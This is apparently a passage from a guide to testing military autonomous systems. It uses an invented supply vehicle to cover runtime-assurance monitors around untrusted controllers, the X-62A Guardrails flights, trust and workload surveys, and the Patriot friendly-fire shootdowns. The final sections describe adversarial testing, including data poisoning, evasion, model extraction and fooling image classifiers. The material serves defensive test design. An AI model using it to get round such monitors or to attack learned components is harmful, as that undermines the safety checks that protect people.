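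These tools have no fixed limit on network size, because a large network with a narrow range of inputs can be easier to verify than a small one with a wide range. The supply vehicle's team should therefore try the tools on its own detector. The competition uses a standard file format, ONNX, so the contract could require the developer to deliver the detector in that format.

### Proving that the vehicle stops in time

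Suppose the vehicle has a monitor that can order an emergency stop. The brakes respond within 0.5 seconds and then slow the vehicle by 4 metres per second every second, compared with 2.5 in an ordinary stop. At top speed, the stopping distance is

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres.

The team wants to prove that the vehicle can't hit a fixed obstacle if the monitor orders the stop while the obstacle is at least 17.5 metres ahead.

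1. The vehicle never exceeds 10 metres per second, so it travels at most 5 metres before the brakes respond.
2. After t seconds of braking, its speed is at most 10 − 4t, so it stops within 2.5 seconds.
3. While braking, it travels at most 10t − 2t², which reaches 12.5 metres at 2.5 seconds.
4. The whole stop therefore takes at most 17.5 metres. The obstacle doesn't move and is at least that far away, so the vehicle can't drive into it.

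If the monitor ordered a stop at exactly 17.5 metres, the vehicle would come to rest touching the obstacle. The team adds 2 metres of clearance, and another metre because the monitor checks the distance ten times a second and the vehicle can travel a metre between checks. At top speed, the monitor has to order a stop whenever an obstacle is within 20.5 metres.

At lower speeds, the monitor could wait longer before ordering a stop, but the same formula can then underestimate the stopping distance. At 5 metres per second it gives 5.6 metres, before the extra clearance. If the planner is accelerating the vehicle by 2 metres per second every second when the monitor orders a stop, and continues until the brakes respond, the vehicle needs 7.25 metres. It would hit an obstacle 5.6 metres away at about 3.6 metres per second. The proof for top speed doesn't have this problem because the vehicle can't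 go any faster. The team can fix the rule by having the monitor cut power to the motor as soon as it orders a stop.

The proof rests on assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings that only tests can support.

| Assumption | If it is wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor registers the obstacle at 20.5 metres or more | It orders the stop too late | Live runs with dummies and other obstacles, including in poor light and tall grass |
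| The brakes slow the vehicle by at least 4 metres per second every second | At 2.5, on wet gravel for example, the stopping distance is 25 metres | Braking runs with a full load on every surface and slope of the route |
| The brakes respond within 0.5 seconds | Each extra 0.1 seconds adds a metre | Timed stops while the vehicle's computer is at its busiest |
| The vehicle never exceeds 10 metres per second | At 11, the stopping distance is 20.6 metres | Speed measurements on the steepest descent |
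| The obstacle stays where it is | A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres before it stops | Observation of how people move along the route, and runs with moving dummies |

The first assumption often fails if the monitor relies on the existing detector. In the earlier live runs, the detector registered people at an average distance of 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the distances follow a normal distribution, it registers about 1 person in 39 at less than 20.5 metres.

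### Putting a monitor around software nobody can verify

The same proof can protect against mistakes by a planner or detector that the team doesn't understand. The arrangement has three parts: an untrusted controller, which normally drives the vehicle; a monitor; and a simple backup, which here is the emergency stop. The Department of Defense calls this runtime assurance and describes the monitor as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy. At each check:

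1. The controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the vehicle could be by the next check if it obeyed.
3. If the backup would still work from there, the vehicle obeys the command.
4. If not, the monitor switches to the backup.

If the backup works when the vehicle sets off, and the monitor allows only commands that keep it working, then the backup will still work at every later check, whatever commands the controller sends. The team has to verify the monitor and the backup, which might be a few hundred lines of code, instead of a detector with millions of parameters.

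A correct design can still have faulty code. Static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, can find errors such as two processes changing the same data at once. Engineers can also isolate the monitor's code so that a fault in the planner can't overwrite the monitor's memory. According to the department, changes to non-critical software then need less extensive testing.

### Monitors on the X-62A

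The X-62A test aircraft had several layers of protection when DARPA's dogfighting software flew it. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits and did not change in a major 2022 upgrade. The Air Force Research Laboratory says safety pilots on board could also disconnect the AI independently, but never had to during the dogfights. That is hard to reconcile with Josh Wallin's account of test pilots switching the software off, unless he meant other flights.

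*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a newer monitor, Guardrails, in more detail. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In a level turn, the radius is

V² / (g × tan φ),

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second (a speed chosen for illustration) and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. If the aircraft is flying straight at a forbidden area, the monitor has to begin the turn at least that far away, plus the distance the aircraft covers while it rolls into the bank.

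Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

The backup's share of the command, λ, is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and reaches 1 at the limit. If λ halves with every 100 metres of margin, for example, the backup supplies half of the command at 100 metres and an eighth at 300 metres.

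The US Air Force Test Pilot School tested Guardrails in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In others, the pilot repeatedly tried to leave the permitted area while descending towards the floor, and Guardrails kept the aircraft inside the area and above the floor.

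The guardrails never commanded more than the permitted 4 g, but the measured force sometimes exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g. The developers still counted every test point as a success. The model assumed that the aircraft approaches a commanded force smoothly, without overshooting, but the real controls were more complicated. The excess was small, but it shows how a correct proof can predict the wrong behaviour for a real machine. The model also ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a single point.

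The aircraft bounced gently near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Guardrails also intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The developers kept the settings that caused the bouncing because they wanted the pilot to retain some control near the limits.

The flights are good evidence that such a monitor can work on a real jet, but weaker evidence that it will contain an AI pilot. By the formula for clean runs, 14 successes would support a success rate of only about 81%, even if the developers had sampled the test points at random. A human trying to break the limits may also make different mistakes from a neural network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested another monitor with a neural network at the controls,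 but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The Guardrails results also come from its developers, one of whom runs a company that develops safety technology for robots.

### Whether a monitor reduces the evidence needed

The Department of Defense's claim that a validated monitor lowers the strength of evidence needed for certification looks sound at first. The supply vehicle must stay at least 2 metres from people in all but fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, which takes 2,995 clean runs to show. With a monitor, the team could instead show that the controller creates a dangerous situation in fewer than 1 in 50 encounters and that the monitor fails in fewer than 1 in 20 of those situations. The two limits multiply to 1 in 1,000. Testing each claim at 97.5% confidence keeps the overall risk of error to no more than 5%, and takes 183 clean runs for the controller and 72 for the monitor, or 255 in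 total.

The controller must have made a dangerous mistake in each of the 72 runs. If it makes one in every 50 encounters, the team would need about 3,600 encounters to collect 72, more than the 2,995 it hoped to avoid. The team therefore has to provoke the mistakes. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs's hazard analysis of formation flight, includes plans to test the monitor with a scripted controller as well as with the neural network.

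A test in which a scripted controller drives the supply vehicle straight at a dummy is too easy if the monitor can detect the dummy clearly. Suppose the real controller makes 20 dangerous approaches in 1,000 encounters, 15 of them because the camera image doesn't show the person. A monitor that uses the same camera will miss those 15 people too. Even if it catches 95% of the other dangerous approaches, the vehicle will come too close in about 15 of every 1,000 encounters. The monitor needs a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, and the team has to test it in conditions where the camera fails.

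With independent sensing, the monitor can greatly reduce the evidence needed about collisions, but not about hazards it doesn't check, such as soft ground. The department also lists the cost of verifying the monitor, and considers defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge.

False alarms reduce the benefit further. At ten checks a second, the monitor makes 30,000 checks on a 30-kilometre journey at top speed. If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 26% of journeys will include an unnecessary emergency stop. Requiring two alarms in a row would almost eliminate independent false alarms, but the vehicle would travel another metre before stopping. It also wouldn't prevent stops caused by a bush that looks like an obstacle at every check.

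A monitor can also interrupt safe behaviour even when its measurements are correct. In an ordinary stop, the planner slows the vehicle to 5 metres per second by the time it is 7 metres from the obstacle, and stops it 2 metres away. The monitor has to allow for the planner releasing the brakes at any moment, so it requires at least 8 metres at that speed and would turn many ordinary stops into emergency stops. The planner should brake earlier or leave more room, and the team should check that the new settings don't make the vehicle too slow.

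Unnecessary emergency stops can injure people too. Suppose a lorry follows 12 metres behind the vehicle, both at 10 metres per second, and the lorry's driver starts to brake 1.5 seconds after the vehicle does. If both brake equally hard, the lorry needs 15 metres more to stop, so it hits the vehicle. A gap of 20 metres would leave 5 metres to spare. The team should count false alarms per journey and set a limit on them before the final tests.

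### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop is a poor backup on the narrow bridge and in an ambush, where the vehicle would be an easy target. The team could program the monitor to let the vehicle onto the bridge only if the way ahead is clear. If the bridge is 60 metres long, the monitor would have to check the whole bridge and the next 20.5 metres of track. The detector's average range is only 40 metres, so this information has to come from another source, such as a camera at the far end.

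A person could still step onto the bridge after the vehicle has entered it. The vehicle could hit the person if it continues and would block the bridge if it stops, so the programme has to decide in advance which hazard takes priority. Stopping is probably right for a person, but for a plastic bag it might be better to continue slowly. That exception depends on the detector distinguishing a bag from a person, so a detection error could again cause a collision.

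In an ambush, a commander might want the supervisor to be able to switch off the monitor so that the vehicle can drive away. The reduced evidence would no longer be enough, because it is sufficient only when the monitor is working. The team would have to test the controller without the monitor, to a standard that the commander accepts for an ambush, or advise against letting the supervisor switch it off. A less drastic option is to keep the checks for people and bridges active and let the supervisor override only the others.

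### Whether anyone can write the right property

Engineers can prove that a vehicle satisfies a property, but that property may not express what people wanted. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) identifies the lack of clear, usable requirements for new kinds of autonomous system as a significant bottleneck for verification. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that tests and monitors, like proofs, need specifications.

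Their example is Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, under which drivers who have overtaken should return to their own side promptly, without cutting in on the vehicle they passed. People learn what that means from instructors and experience. If the supply vehicle passes a slow cart, one engineer might require a gap of 10 metres before it moves back, and another a gap of 2 seconds. A 2-second gap is 20 metres at 10 metres per second, but only 6 metres at 3 metres per second. A proof can show that the vehicle meets either requirement, but not which requirement is better.

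A rule against making another driver slow down also can't be precise without limits on what that driver might do. Hobbs's analysis has a similar gap, because its monitor has to keep the aircraft safe for "reasonable lead aircraft dynamics". Engineers have to replace "reasonable" with numerical limits before they can prove that it does, and the proof won't cover a lead aircraft that turns more sharply than those limits.

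A property can also be true of a vehicle that doesn't work. A vehicle with a covered camera satisfies "whenever the detector reports an obstacle within 20.5 metres, the monitor orders a stop", because its detector never reports anything. "The vehicle never hits anybody" is also true if the vehicle never moves. The team needs to write properties about real obstacles as well as reported ones, and add one about progress, for example that the vehicle sets off within 10 seconds when the way is clear.

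The objection is largely right, but formal verification is still useful. Some important properties are simple enough to write down, such as staying inside a boundary or remaining stationary until the supervisor releases the vehicle. Writing a property precisely can also expose a bad requirement before anyone builds the system, as model checking did with the stop command.

The team can test the property itself as well. It could show experienced drivers 20 short scenes, ask which are unacceptable, and compare their answers with the property. If they reject a scene that the property allows, the property probably needs another condition. The team could also put ten known faults into the model, such as a planner that ignores every second stop command, and see how many the model checker reports. If it misses three, the properties have gaps, although catching all ten wouldn't prove that they have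 none.

Some behaviour will remain too hard to define. For example, the vehicle should respond sensibly to a soldier's raised hand, which might mean "stop", "wait" or "hello", depending on who raises it and why. The team should test this response with soldiers and experienced judges, and use proofs only for what the vehicle does once it has decided to stop.

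## Human-machine interaction: surveys, workload and trust measures

A proof about the emergency stop doesn't cover the supervisor, who may send "proceed" at the wrong moment or fail to notice that a vehicle needs help. The supply vehicle's team therefore has to test the supervisor and the vehicles together. (The vehicle's figures are again invented.)

Porter and colleagues want testers to measure at least usability, workload and trust. Usability is how easily the supervisor can get a vehicle to do what they intend. Workload is how much a task demands compared with what the supervisor can give. Trust is the supervisor's belief that they can depend on the vehicle when something is at stake. Testers also need to measure how well the people and machines perform together, for example by counting loads delivered and near misses.

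Good results on the first three don't guarantee the fourth. A supervisor might find the screen easy to use, have little to do and trust the vehicles completely, and so miss a vehicle that is driving towards a person.

Bad interfaces can contribute to deaths. Ten sailors died in 2017 when the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

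### Questionnaires for usability and workload

The System Usability Scale has ten statements, alternately positive and negative, which operators rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each positive statement contributes its rating minus 1, and each negative one contributes 5 minus its rating. The team adds the ten contributions and multiplies by 2.5, which gives a score from 0 to 100. An operator who rates every statement 4 gets a score of 50, because agreeing with the negative statements offsets agreeing with the positive ones. The score is not a percentage, so 72 doesn't mean operators completed 72% of their tasks.

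Suppose 12 operators give the control screen a mean score of 72, with a standard deviation of 15. The 95% confidence interval is

72 ± 2.20 × 15 / √12 = 72 ± 9.5,

or about 62 to 82. If the requirement is a mean of 70, the result doesn't show whether the screen meets it. The team would need about 38 operators to narrow the interval to 5 points either way. Asking the same 12 people three times wouldn't have the same effect, because their ratings wouldn't be independent.

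The team should also count errors. For machines that carry out a person's orders on their own, Porter and colleagues recommend recording how often the machine starts the wrong task and whether the operator can tell which task it is pursuing. If 3 of 60 orders send a vehicle to the wrong place, the screen needs improvement even if operators like it.

The NASA Task Load Index measures workload by having the operator rate six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. For performance, 0 is perfect and 100 is failure. The operator then picks the factor that mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs. A factor's weight is the number of times the operator picked it.

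| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990 / 15 = 66. Many testers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which is 52 here because it counts physical demand as much as mental demand. Either version is acceptable if the team uses it throughout.

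A low workload score isn't always good. Performance falls when people have too much to do, but also when they have so little that they get bored or complacent. An average over a shift can hide both problems. A supervisor whose workload score is 20 for seven and a half hours and 90 for half an hour, while four vehicles are stuck at a bridge, averages about 24.

Automation may also replace the work of doing a task with the work of watching the machine. To test whether a new display reduces workload, the team should have the same supervisors run the same scenario with and without it, half of them using the display first. If the change in workload score has a standard deviation of 8 points across 12 supervisors, the team can estimate the average change to within about 5 points. With two separate groups of 12, whose scores have a standard deviation of 15, the team could estimate it only to within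 about 13 points.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 statements, some about trust and some about distrust. Despite its popularity, its development and validation have gaps. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) point out that its developers tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they got from the words to the statements. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, which tested the scale in two studies, notes that it had not yet been comprehensively validated. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, examined whether the questionnaire could bias people's answers.

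Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed a shorter alternative, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). It has four statements about how well people understand the system and five about how well they think it performs. In separate military-affiliated and civilian samples, Wojton, Porter and colleagues found that the answers fell into these two groups, and that both scores predicted scores on related measures. This is reasonable evidence that TOAST measures something coherent, but scores that predict other attitudes may not predict what people do.

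The team should report the two TOAST scores separately. On a seven-point scale, a supervisor who averages 2 for understanding and 6.5 for performance has an overall average of 4.5, the same as someone who averages 4.5 on both. The first supervisor thinks the vehicle works very well but doesn't know its limits, and is probably more likely to rely on it in the wrong conditions.

Trust also varies with the situation. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* reports that situational trust is separable from general trust in automation, and that people's scores differed after they watched a video of a near failure. Porter and colleagues want testers to ask about trust for each task and set of conditions, because people usually answer "It depends" when asked whether they trust the system.

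Supervisors should complete the workload index straight after each scenario, before they forget how busy they were. They should complete the usability scale after they have used all the main functions, but before any group discussion, where the most senior person could influence the others' answers. The team can measure trust before training, after training and at the end of testing to see how it changes with experience.

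### How a survey goes wrong

Leading questions suggest an answer. For example, "How much did the new alarm help you?" implies that it helped. "Was the alarm clear and timely?" combines two questions, so a supervisor who found it clear but late can't accurately answer yes or no. The team could instead ask separately how easy the alarm was to understand and whether it came too early, too late or at the right time.

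Testers can also easily invalidate a trust scale by altering its components, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025). If the team drops the three TOAST statements it finds awkward, it can't rely on the full version's validation or compare its scores with earlier ones.

**Unrepresentative crews** bias survey scores. The developer's engineers may give the control screen 85 because they designed it, while a tired corporal with two days' training would give it 55. Surveying more engineers would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct the score. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) requires developmental tests of defence business systems in which actual operators perform tasks from start to finish. The supply vehicle isn't a business system, but its team has the same reason to test it this way.

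**Averages of unrelated questions** have no clear meaning. If supervisors rate the chair at 6, the map at 6 and the warning about people on the track at 1, the average of 4.3 looks tolerable. A better chair would raise the average without making anybody safer. The team should combine answers only if it has evidence that the questions measure the same thing.

### Trust as behaviour

To measure reliance directly, the team can record when supervisors follow the vehicle's advice and compare that with whether the advice was right.

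Suppose that when a vehicle halts, it now advises its supervisor to proceed or to wait, and the supervisor can accept or reject the advice. Ten supervisors each make 20 of these decisions in a simulator.

| Vehicle's advice | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that supervisors accept, here 30 of 40 cases (75%). Under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject, here 10 of 160 cases (6%). These supervisors catch only a quarter of the vehicle's mistakes, but a questionnaire might show high trust, which would look like good news because the vehicle is usually right.

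The supervisors also add nothing to the vehicle's accuracy. There are only two options, so rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision and rejecting right advice leads to the wrong one. The supervisors make 150 + 10 = 160 right decisions, as many as the vehicle would have made alone.

The 75% figure still combines mistakes of different severity. Suppose 10 of the 40 wrong answers are "proceed" with a person in the way, and the other 30 are "wait" on a clear track. Supervisors who accept 3 of the dangerous answers and 27 of the harmless ones have the same over-reliance rate as supervisors who accept 9 and 21, but the second group endangers three times as many people. The team should report the two kinds of mistake separately. It should also report each supervisor's results, because one careless person could account for many of the 30 accepted errors.

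Calibrated trust means that people rely on the system more where it is more reliable. If a vehicle's advice is right for 114 of 120 daytime decisions (95%) but only 46 of 80 at night (58%), supervisors should accept less of it at night. If they accept 90% both by day and at night, their trust isn't calibrated, but this can't be seen from the total of 180 acceptances alone.

None of this works if the test plan forces supervisors to use the advice. Porter and colleagues point out that ordinary tests usually require people to use the equipment, so testers never learn whether people would choose to use it. In service, troops leave equipment behind, switch it off or ignore it, even when ordered to use it. The study recommends mixing structured tests with freer ones in which use is optional.

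### Whether trust scores predict reliance

In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested whether TOAST scores match what people do. They told participants recruited online to sort pictures of full cartridges, which soldiers needed, from empty casings, which had to go to a warehouse. An automated assistant called Helper could do the sorting. Of the 419 people who started, 120 left early and the researchers removed five, leaving 294.

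The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of Helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and an introduction meant to give either a high or a low understanding of it. Participants first decided whether to use Helper for each picture, then for groups of four pictures, with varying penalties for mistakes. They completed TOAST before training and after each phase.

Participants settled into a steady level of reliance after about 15 decisions on average. The number of people who chose to do the work themselves was closely related to the penalty for a mistake. But participants' steady level of reliance did not correlate with their TOAST scores at the end of the experiment.

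That result is a good reason not to substitute the questionnaire for observing behaviour. It may not apply to soldiers, because the participants were online volunteers who earned a dollar or two and faced no danger. Porter and Fealing still suggest that widespread use of TOAST would help researchers predict how well people will accept new systems, but their own result on reliance gives little support for that.

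For the supply vehicle's team, TOAST is more useful for finding out why supervisors rely on the vehicle too much or too little. Low understanding scores among supervisors who accept wrong advice would suggest that they need better training on the vehicle's limits. High scores in the same group would suggest that they think they understand the vehicle when they don't, or that they understand it but are too busy to check its advice.

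### Noticing failures and taking over

The tests should match the supervisor's role. When a person has to approve each action, the Department of Defense recommends focusing on whether the interface helps them make informed decisions. When a person only monitors, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. The supply vehicle's supervisor does both, monitoring it on the road and deciding for it when it halts. The team also has to test the handover between these roles, including what the vehicle does if nobody answers.

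The planned test described earlier, which stages faults for 29 supervisors, can show that supervisors are able to respond within 15 seconds, but not that they would notice a fault after six quiet hours. People are bad at watching for rare events, and a supervisor who has just arrived for a test expects something to happen. Porter and colleagues recommend a long period of ordinary use before the formal test, because complacency usually develops gradually.

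The team could let supervisors work normal shifts for several weeks, then insert one fault at an unpredictable time in each of 29 eight-hour shifts. Those 29 shifts take 232 hours, while a test with 29 faults in quick succession takes an afternoon. If supervisors respond correctly to all 29 faults in the short test but only 21 in the long one, the long test's result is the relevant one for a six-month deployment.

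Some of the faults should not set off an alarm. If supervisors respond to all 17 faults with an alarm but only 4 of the 12 without one, they are responding to the alarm rather than monitoring the vehicles, and the official can't count on them to catch a failure that the vehicle doesn't detect. For each fault, the team should record when the supervisor noticed it, when they acted and whether the action was right. A supervisor who takes 12 seconds to notice a fault and 2 more to act needs a better warning. One who notices quickly but is slow to act may need a clearer picture of what is happening.

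To test the supervisor's understanding of the situation, the team can pause the simulator, hide the screen and ask what each vehicle is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. These questions cover perception, comprehension and projection, the three parts of situational awareness. The team should ask them in separate runs from those that measure response times, because the pause gives supervisors time to think and would distort the measurements.

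Even a realistic simulator can produce better results than a system will achieve in use. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, describes software that helped doctors find more cancers in medical images during controlled experiments. In clinics, it raised costs without improving detection rates, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. This is another reason for the planned field exercise, and the team should continue its measurements once the vehicles are in use.

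Porter and colleagues advise "extreme skepticism" when a programme adds human oversight late to make up for a deficient system. If the obstacle detector misses people at night and the developer proposes that the supervisor watch for them, the developer should have to show that a supervisor can do so while overseeing four vehicles.

### The Patriot shootdowns

US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery wrongly classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired under self-defence rules and killed both airmen, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16,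 whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt, according to Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004).

Accounts of what caused the shootdowns differ. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the loss of the Tornado, although other systems might have prevented it. The Cove finds no single cause, and the foreword to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* traces the shootdowns to how the military acquired and developed the software. These explanations are compatible, since a misclassification kills someone only if the crew or the firing rules allow the system to fire.

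The mix of targets made the crews' task much harder. According to Brookings, the first 30 days of combat included 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have been expected to counter. If batteries mistook 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, they would have about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so nearly a third of alarms would be false. A test in which most targets were missiles would not prepare a crew for that mix.

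Live tests also couldn't have shown that such errors were rare enough. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,500. By the formula for clean runs, testers would need more than 61,000 friendly flights without a shootdown to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower. The rate near the batteries was probably higher, because many of those sorties never flew close to a battery, but a convincing live test would still have needed a very large number of flights.

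Testers can measure how crews respond to a false classification with far fewer runs. They could insert 40 false classifications among many correct ones in a simulator and count how many the crew rejects in the time available. Testers can't calculate that proportion from the Patriot shootdowns alone, because it also depends on how many false classifications crews caught. Bertuccelli complained that even open reports on Patriot ignored problems of human supervisory control.

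Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, proposed much more restrictive rules of engagement as another remedy if the batteries couldn't tell a missile from an aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Such rules would have reduced the harm from false classifications but wouldn't have helped the crews spot them. The supply vehicle's team could similarly forbid "proceed" in the village, whatever the vehicle advises.

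Misidentification is still a danger. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The mistake alone doesn't show whether the ship's crew relied too heavily on a machine.

### Measures from human teams

The military often calls an autonomous system a teammate when it is closer to a tool. Porter and colleagues say true teammates affect each other's situation, share a higher goal and adjust their decisions to each other. The supply vehicle is a tool because it follows orders but doesn't decide to take over another vehicle's delivery when its supervisor is overloaded. Its test team can therefore measure the vehicle's tasks and the supervisor's tasks without judging which of them should have taken on a job.

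Methods for studying human teams are still useful for human-machine interaction. One is to test different kinds of people on the same scenarios. Porter and colleagues say that military tests usually make little or no effort to control which operators get which runs. They recommend treating operator characteristics as a factor in the test design, like weather or speed.

Another method compares the machine's record of the situation with the human's understanding of it at the same moment. For example, the vehicle may have recorded a person ahead while the supervisor thinks the track is clear. That disagreement should carry more weight than one about the remaining fuel.

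Working out how much each member contributed to the result is harder. A basketball player who scores little may create most of a team's chances, and a weak player can win because of strong teammates. Porter and colleagues suggest starting with sports statistics and Shapley values. A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average of what a member adds to the team across every order in which the members could join.

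Suppose the vehicles deliver 10 loads a day with the autonomous software alone, because they stay put whenever its confidence is low. They deliver 6 when supervisors drive them by remote control without the software, and 20 with both. The software adds 10 loads if counted first and 20 − 6 = 14 if counted second, so its share is the average, 12. The supervisors add 6 if counted first and 20 − 10 = 10 if counted second, so their share is 8.

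These shares can reveal a member who contributes almost nothing, but they may not be enough to decide whether to keep the supervisors. For that, the official needs to know how far deliveries would fall without them, in this case from 20 to 10. Neither calculation includes safety, so the team also has to compare near misses. Porter and colleagues expect that such methods will need more research before they suit military teams.

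### Whether designers can build in trust

Many companies and researchers want developers to "build in" trust, for example through transparency. Tate, also at the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that design and testing can't do this.

His first reason is that different people need different things. A commander needs justified confidence in a system before authorising it, while an operator needs to know when to rely on it. The public may respond to something else. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the airline's president and the captain's wife were on the first flight, which might reassure passengers but was irrelevant to regulators.

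Tate also argues that an operator's trust changes with experience and with influences outside the system, so designers can't set it in advance. Transparency doesn't solve this problem, because the explanation that helps an operator may not convince a regulator. He concludes that no existing design method reliably produces appropriate trust in everyone, and that developers will often have to find what works by trial and error with the people concerned.

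Tate quotes Palmer and Zwillinger, who take the opposite position that trust, like quality, must be built in from the start and not "bolted on" afterwards. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Palmer and Zwillinger mainly mean making systems trustworthy. Tate also accepts that design matters a great deal. He defines a system as trustworthy only if its intended users will dependably use it correctly, and he warns that later changes to training or screens generally can't repair a badly designed division of work.

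Tate is more convincing about the operator's reliance than about trustworthiness. Engineers can build a short stopping distance into a vehicle, but a supervisor who has seen it fail may rely on it differently from one who hasn't. The Department of Defense similarly treats trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure, and leaves military leaders to manage personal differences in trust through education, training and operations.

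The supply vehicle's team could test the argument by randomly assigning 40 new supervisors to two courses, one that shows only successful runs and one that also shows the vehicle's typical mistakes, then giving both groups the same advice in the simulator. If the first group accepts 70% of the wrong advice and the second 35%, the vehicle's design can't explain the difference. The team would then have to treat the course as part of what it is testing. If the army later cut the course from five days to two, the team would need to measure reliance again, even if the vehicle hadn't changed.

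## Adversaries, updates and learning after acceptance

A shorter course for supervisors is only one of many changes that can make an old test result misleading. Enemies look for weaknesses, developers replace software, commanders think of new uses, and some systems learn in service. (The vehicle's figures are again invented.)

The Department of Defense expects testing to continue after the forces accept an autonomous system, partly because many of the worst failures are too rare to appear in a trial. If the four supply vehicles meet 200 people a day, they will have 36,000 encounters in six months. That is about 12 times the 2,995 clean runs that would support the claim that they keep clear of people.

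### Enemies choose the conditions

A failure rate describes conditions that occur by chance, but an enemy can make rare conditions common. Suppose the obstacle detector mistakes a heap of wet sacks for a person and the vehicle halts. If this happens once in 500 journeys, it hardly matters. But an enemy who has seen it happen can leave sacks on the track every day, wherever a halted vehicle is easiest to attack.

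In adversarial testing, people or software play the enemy and look for weaknesses in the system. They may deceive its sensors, exploit predictable behaviour, or attack its software and data links. The Department of Defense says few proven techniques exist for testing these weaknesses.

Attackers can fool a learned component, such as an image classifier, by leaving its network unchanged and adjusting an image until the network labels it wrongly. This reverses training, in which developers adjust the network until it labels a fixed set of images correctly. Porter and colleagues cite researchers who made a network label a panda as a gibbon, and others who 3D-printed a turtle that a network labeled a gun.

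Attackers can also learn a lot just by watching. Porter and colleagues describe software from OpenAI that played the team video game Dota 2. In its first match against professionals, in 2018, the software did well early on, but within a single game the professionals worked out how it played and how to beat it. A retrained version beat the world champions 2–0 the next year. When OpenAI let the public play against it for a few days, some players found ways to win consistently. Two wins against the champions did not show that the software could withstand thousands of people looking for a flaw.

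### Designing and reporting an adversarial test

The team should first decide what the attackers want to achieve, what they know and how much they can spend. It could use two groups of attackers, one that watches the supply vehicle from a hillside and one that gets a copy of the detector. Porter and colleagues advise assuming that an enemy will eventually obtain the network, and note that someone who can send it enough inputs and see the outputs may be able to recreate it. Comparing the two groups' results shows how much protection secrecy gives until an enemy has the network.

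The Department of Defense's 2024 manual names four techniques that tests of survivability and lethality must include:

- data poisoning, which corrupts the data used to train or test a model
- evasion, which deceives the model in use
- interrogation, which draws information out of the system by querying it
- extraction, which uses AI techniques to retrieve specific information from data

The team should also test the vehicle with damaged sensors, because a network that works well in ideal conditions may do badly after losing a sensor.

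Attackers should repeat any attack that works. If sacks stop the vehicle in 18 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 68% to 99%. Testers should also report that the hillside group needed nine hours to discover the trick, that supervisors recognised it in five of the 18 cases, and that the halts lasted four minutes on average. They should include which attacks failed and how much effort those took.

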